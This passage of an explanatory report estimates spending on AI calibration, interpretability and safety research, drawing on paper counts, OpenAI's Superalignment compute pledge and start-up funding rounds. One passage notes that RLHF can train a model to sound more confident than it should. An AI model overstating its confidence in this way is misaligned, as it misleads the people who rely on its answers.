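| Interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% |
| Three smaller categories | 5 | 6% |

Calibration and uncertainty have no category of their own. A paper on either would most naturally fall under honest AI, which covers whether models report their beliefs accurately, or robustness, which covers how they handle unusual inputs. Those two categories have 13 papers in total, and some of the robustness papers are about deliberate attacks. Interpretability has 19 papers, most of them from Anthropic, so its large share partly reflects one company's interests.

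Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a much larger sample of 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. They split credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, the companies wrote 1,527 papers, of which 24 mentioned hallucinations, coding errors or factual errors in the title or abstract.

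That is 1.6% of the companies' papers, twice the universities' share of 0.8% (28 of 3,578), though Strauss and colleagues treat it as a sign that companies neglect the problems that appear once customers use a model. The search terms left out "calibration" and "uncertainty", so the count would miss a paper that used only those words.

Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify 378 publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind from their titles. The share about safety fell over time at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI. Readers objected that the count missed posts on Anthropic's separate alignment site, and that companies publish little of their research on frontier language models. The second objection applies to every count in this section.

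Some developers' technical reports, including those on GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, include tests that measure calibration or penalise wrong answers. These tests cost too little to reveal much about spending. Putting all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to a model costs about $216 at the earlier price of $20 per million output tokens, assuming 2,500 tokens per answer, including reasoning.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

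In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to Superalignment, a new team set up to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. The pledge was for AI safety in general, so it would not have counted as earmarked money even if OpenAI had kept it. Citing about six people familiar with the team, Fortune (2024) reported in May 2024 that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors and that its computing budget never came close to 20%. A later New Yorker investigation put the share at 1% to 2%, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

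The pledge was also vague. Quartz reported that one person told Fortune OpenAI had never made clear whether it meant 20% or 5% a year for four years. If OpenAI's computing cost $1 billion a year, the first reading would have been worth $800 million over four years and the second $200 million. At 1% to 2%, the team would have received $10 million to $20 million a year.

The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. That August, Fortune (2024) quoted Leike as writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and named eight further departures. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, wrote that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its wider research. The departures are some evidence about morale, but they don't show how many safety researchers stayed or whether any of those who stayed worked on calibration.

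### What investors have paid for

Start-ups usually announce how much they raise, so investors' money is easier to trace. The best-funded interpretability company in this count is Goodfire. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced a $150 million round in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. That brought its total to $209 million, according to Torrence's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic as an investor in that earlier round. The money also funds work beyond explaining models, because Goodfire wants to use what it learns to edit and retrain them.

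Themis AI, co-founded by the MIT professor Daniela Rus, is the clearest example of a company that sells uncertainty estimates. Its software, Capsa, adds them to a customer's existing model, and the company hopes it can also identify which of a language model's chains of reasoning have the highest confidence, according to MIT News. The company database Employbl lists a single undated seed round of $2.8 million. Such databases can miss later rounds, but even ten times that amount would be small compared with what Goodfire has raised.

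Cleanlab raised $30 million and once had more than 30 employees. Its algorithms find mislabelled data without a second human reviewer, and it also worked on evaluating language models' answers. Handshake, which supplies labelled data to AI developers, bought the company in January 2026, and nine employees joined Handshake, according to TechCrunch's *AI data labeler Handshake buys Cleanlab, an acquisition target of multiple others*. In *Letter from the CEO*, Cleanlab's chief executive, Northcutt (2026), wrote that the team would now concentrate on producing the best data for training frontier models. Several companies had wanted to buy Cleanlab, so its skills were in demand, though apparently more for improving training data than for checking answers separately.

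Larger sums have gone to companies that promise fewer hallucinations. Scaled Cognition raised $100 million in June 2026 at a reported valuation of $750 million, and Khosla Ventures led the round (Dina, 2026, *Scaled Cognition raises $100M led by Khosla*). Its founders want a different model design with results that are "provably reliable", as its chief executive said in an interview (quoted in PYMNTS, 2026, *Scaled Cognition Raises $100 Million to Address AI Hallucinations*). Resect AI emerged in September with $25 million (Schlosser, 2026, *Startup takes on AI hallucinations with $25M*). Axiomatic AI raised $18 million in March for an engineering platform that includes uncertainty quantification as one of several parts (Goulart, 2026, *Axiomatic AI Raises $18M Seed Round*).

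The largest round is the hardest to classify. In October 2026 TypeSafe AI announced that it had raised $870 million at a valuation of $7.5 billion. Instead of text, its model, Jev, gives other software probabilities, which the company calls "calibrated decisions", according to UA.News' *TypeSafe AI raises $870 mln at a $7.5 bln valuation*. In the announcement, *TypeSafe A raises Series AI* (2026), TypeSafe AI promises developers more models and better infrastructure but doesn't mention calibration. Neither source gives a measured calibration error.

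| Company | Main purpose | Raised | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Interpretability | $209 million | To February 2026 |
| Themis AI | Uncertainty estimates | $2.8 million | Undated |
| Cleanlab | Finding wrong labels and unreliable answers | $30 million | Before its sale in January 2026 |
| Axiomatic AI | Verified engineering, with uncertainty estimates | $18 million | March 2026 |
| Scaled Cognition | Models that don't hallucinate | $100 million | June 2026 |
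| Resect AI | Reducing hallucinations | $25 million | September 2026 |
| TypeSafe AI | Automating decisions with probabilities | $870 million | October 2026 |

On a strict reading, only Themis AI and Cleanlab raised money to estimate how reliable an output is. Together they raised about $33 million, less than a sixth of Goodfire's total. A broader count that includes Scaled Cognition, Resect AI and Axiomatic AI comes to $176 million, close to what Goodfire raised. If TypeSafe AI is also included, the total exceeds $1 billion, five times Goodfire's.

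On the strict reading, which fits the definition of earmarked money used so far, investors seem to have favoured explanation over calibration. But TypeSafe AI's round suggests that they will pay a great deal for probabilities inside a product that automates work. None of the seven companies raised money mainly to detect unfamiliar inputs. The list isn't complete, and a few missing start-ups could easily change the strict comparison.

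### Safety's share of published research

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET, has made the broadest count of safety research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023. Annual output grew by 312% over that period, but safety made up only about 2% of AI research because AI research as a whole was growing too.

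To find these articles, CSET staff labelled a sample by hand. Engineers then used keyword rules and similar clues to label many more, and trained a classifier on the results. ETO kept only rules that were right for at least 74% of the articles they flagged, and it warns that the totals are estimates. Its definition of safety includes robustness to distribution shift, explainability, bias, and how people and AI systems work together, but doesn't name calibration. The 2% is therefore a generous estimate of safety research, and it can't be used to estimate how much work addresses uncertainty.

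Newer ETO figures show that American organisations contributed to 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. Microsoft contributed to 326, IBM to 241 and Meta to 124. The ten most active companies together account for at most about 3% of the articles. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among them, though databases of academic papers can miss work that companies publish on their own websites. Strauss and colleagues collected Anthropic's papers from its site because their main database contained none.

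For a split by topic, the main source is older. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, grouped papers by which other papers they cited, then kept the groups in which a substantial share of the work concerned safety. Eight groups remained, with 15,197 papers:

| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6,154 | 40% |
| Interpretability | 5,004 | 33% |
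| Learning what people want from an AI system | 4,039 | 27% |

Toner and Acharya didn't search for uncertainty as a topic. Robustness includes failures on unfamiliar inputs, but 4,406 of the robustness papers belong to a group almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs someone has altered to fool a model. They also left "distributional shift" out of their search terms because researchers use the phrase across so much of machine learning. A paper on calibrating a classifier may also be grouped with ordinary statistics or computer vision papers, so a count of safety research would miss it.

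### A range for yearly spending

Published papers allow a rough estimate of what developers spend. Delaney and colleagues counted 80 papers over 31 months. These include about seven a year on interpretability, or about twelve a year on interpretability, robustness and honest AI combined. The low estimate assumes that each paper takes three person-years, that a person-year costs $1 million including computing, and that companies publish all their work. The high estimate assumes six person-years per paper at $2 million each, and multiplies the result by five to allow for unpublished work, other companies and growth since 2024.

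A funding round usually pays for several years of work, so the low estimate spreads Goodfire's latest $150 million over three years. It leaves out every other start-up. The high estimate adds the 2026 rounds of Scaled Cognition, Resect AI and Axiomatic AI, for a total of $293 million, and spreads it over two years. For governments and foundations, the estimate of $200 million to $300 million over a decade works out to $20 million to $30 million a year. The high estimate adds $25 million a year for the part of wider safety programmes that relates to these problems.

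| Source | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | $21 million | $720 million |
| Start-ups | $50 million | $147 million |
| Governments and foundations | $20 million | $55 million |
| Total per year | $91 million | $922 million |

Counting all of TypeSafe AI's round, also spread over two years, would add $435 million and bring the high total to about $1.4 billion.

The developers' row accounts for most of the gap between the two totals, and everything in it except the number of papers is a guess. Halving the allowance for unpublished work would cut the high total by $360 million. The estimate leaves out ordinary university grants and the cost of engineers who reduce hallucinations as part of building a product.

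### Next to $725 billion of capital spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The range above is 0.01% to 0.13% of that, or what the four companies would spend in a little over one hour to about eleven hours at a steady pace.

This comparison is imperfect because capital spending buys land, buildings, chips and power equipment that last for years, while a research grant mostly pays salaries. If the assets bought with the $725 billion last five years on average, the spending comes to $145 billion a year, and the range becomes 0.06% to 0.6%. The companies also expect to recover the money from customers, and they use their data centres for search, advertising and business software as well as for frontier models.

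Research results are also much easier to share than chips. Once someone publishes a training reward that reduces overconfidence, every developer can copy it, but each needs its own processors. The two sums overlap, because safety researchers run their experiments on the same processors. In its 2023 pledge, OpenAI promised computing power, not cash.

A fairer comparison would set this work against the companies' spending on research into AI, but they don't publish figures that separate the two.

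### Whether it is enough

Yoshua Bengio and other prominent researchers have called for companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Finke also thinks the share should be very high but doesn't name a figure. A fixed share is easy to state, and it would stop companies from cutting safety work whenever a product launch needs the staff or computing power.

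But a large safety budget could do little to improve calibration. Suppose a company spent a third of its $3 billion research budget on safety and divided that money in the same proportions as the 80 papers. Interpretability would get about $240 million, robustness $130 million and honest AI $40 million. The most, about $390 million, would go to better use of human feedback. That category includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which can train a model to sound more confident than it should, so the company could meet its safety spending target while its models became less well calibrated.

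A target also needs a definition of safety research, and Delaney and colleagues accept that there is no clear boundary between research that makes AI safer and research that makes it more capable. RLHF, for example, began as a safety technique but also made chatbots far more useful. A company could meet a target by relabelling work it would have done anyway. OpenAI's pledge specified a precise percentage, but outsiders learned what happened to it only because people spoke to reporters.

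People who see reliability as ordinary product work point to the same overlap. On this view, a model that invents court cases is a bad product, so its developer will pay to fix it from the product budget. Delaney and colleagues expect robustness to be key to selling AI for high-stakes uses. PYMNTS cites a 2025 Wall Street Journal report that leading developers had begun training models to say "I don't know". In Strauss and colleagues' sample, only 55% of the papers on accuracy counted as safety and reliability research. If developers used 1% of $725 billion worth of capacity to make answers more reliable, that would be $7.25 billion, nearly eight times the high estimate.

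Nobody outside the companies can check such a figure, which is the main weakness of this view. Strauss and colleagues argue that the firms best placed to study failures in use have financial reasons to play them down. They found signs that published AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, possibly for competitive reasons. They want companies to give accredited researchers access to records of how their models behave in use. For calibration, these records would be more informative than a budget, because outsiders could compare the models' stated confidence with how often they are right on the questions people really ask.

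Companies also tend to fix the problems customers complain about, and they bear only part of the harm from errors customers miss. A lawyer will learn that a case was fabricated when a judge notices, but someone who asks about an obscure drug interaction may never learn that the model hadn't been tested on anything like that question.

Money is probably not the main obstacle to better calibration, since the known fixes take little computation on small models and most benchmarks still penalise caution. Interpretability research, however, could use far more money than investors have given it, because specialists still have to interpret each circuit by hand.

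Access to training data may be the scarcest resource for OOD detection. A developer could test detectors against the text its own model was trained on, but outside researchers can't, no matter how large their grants are.
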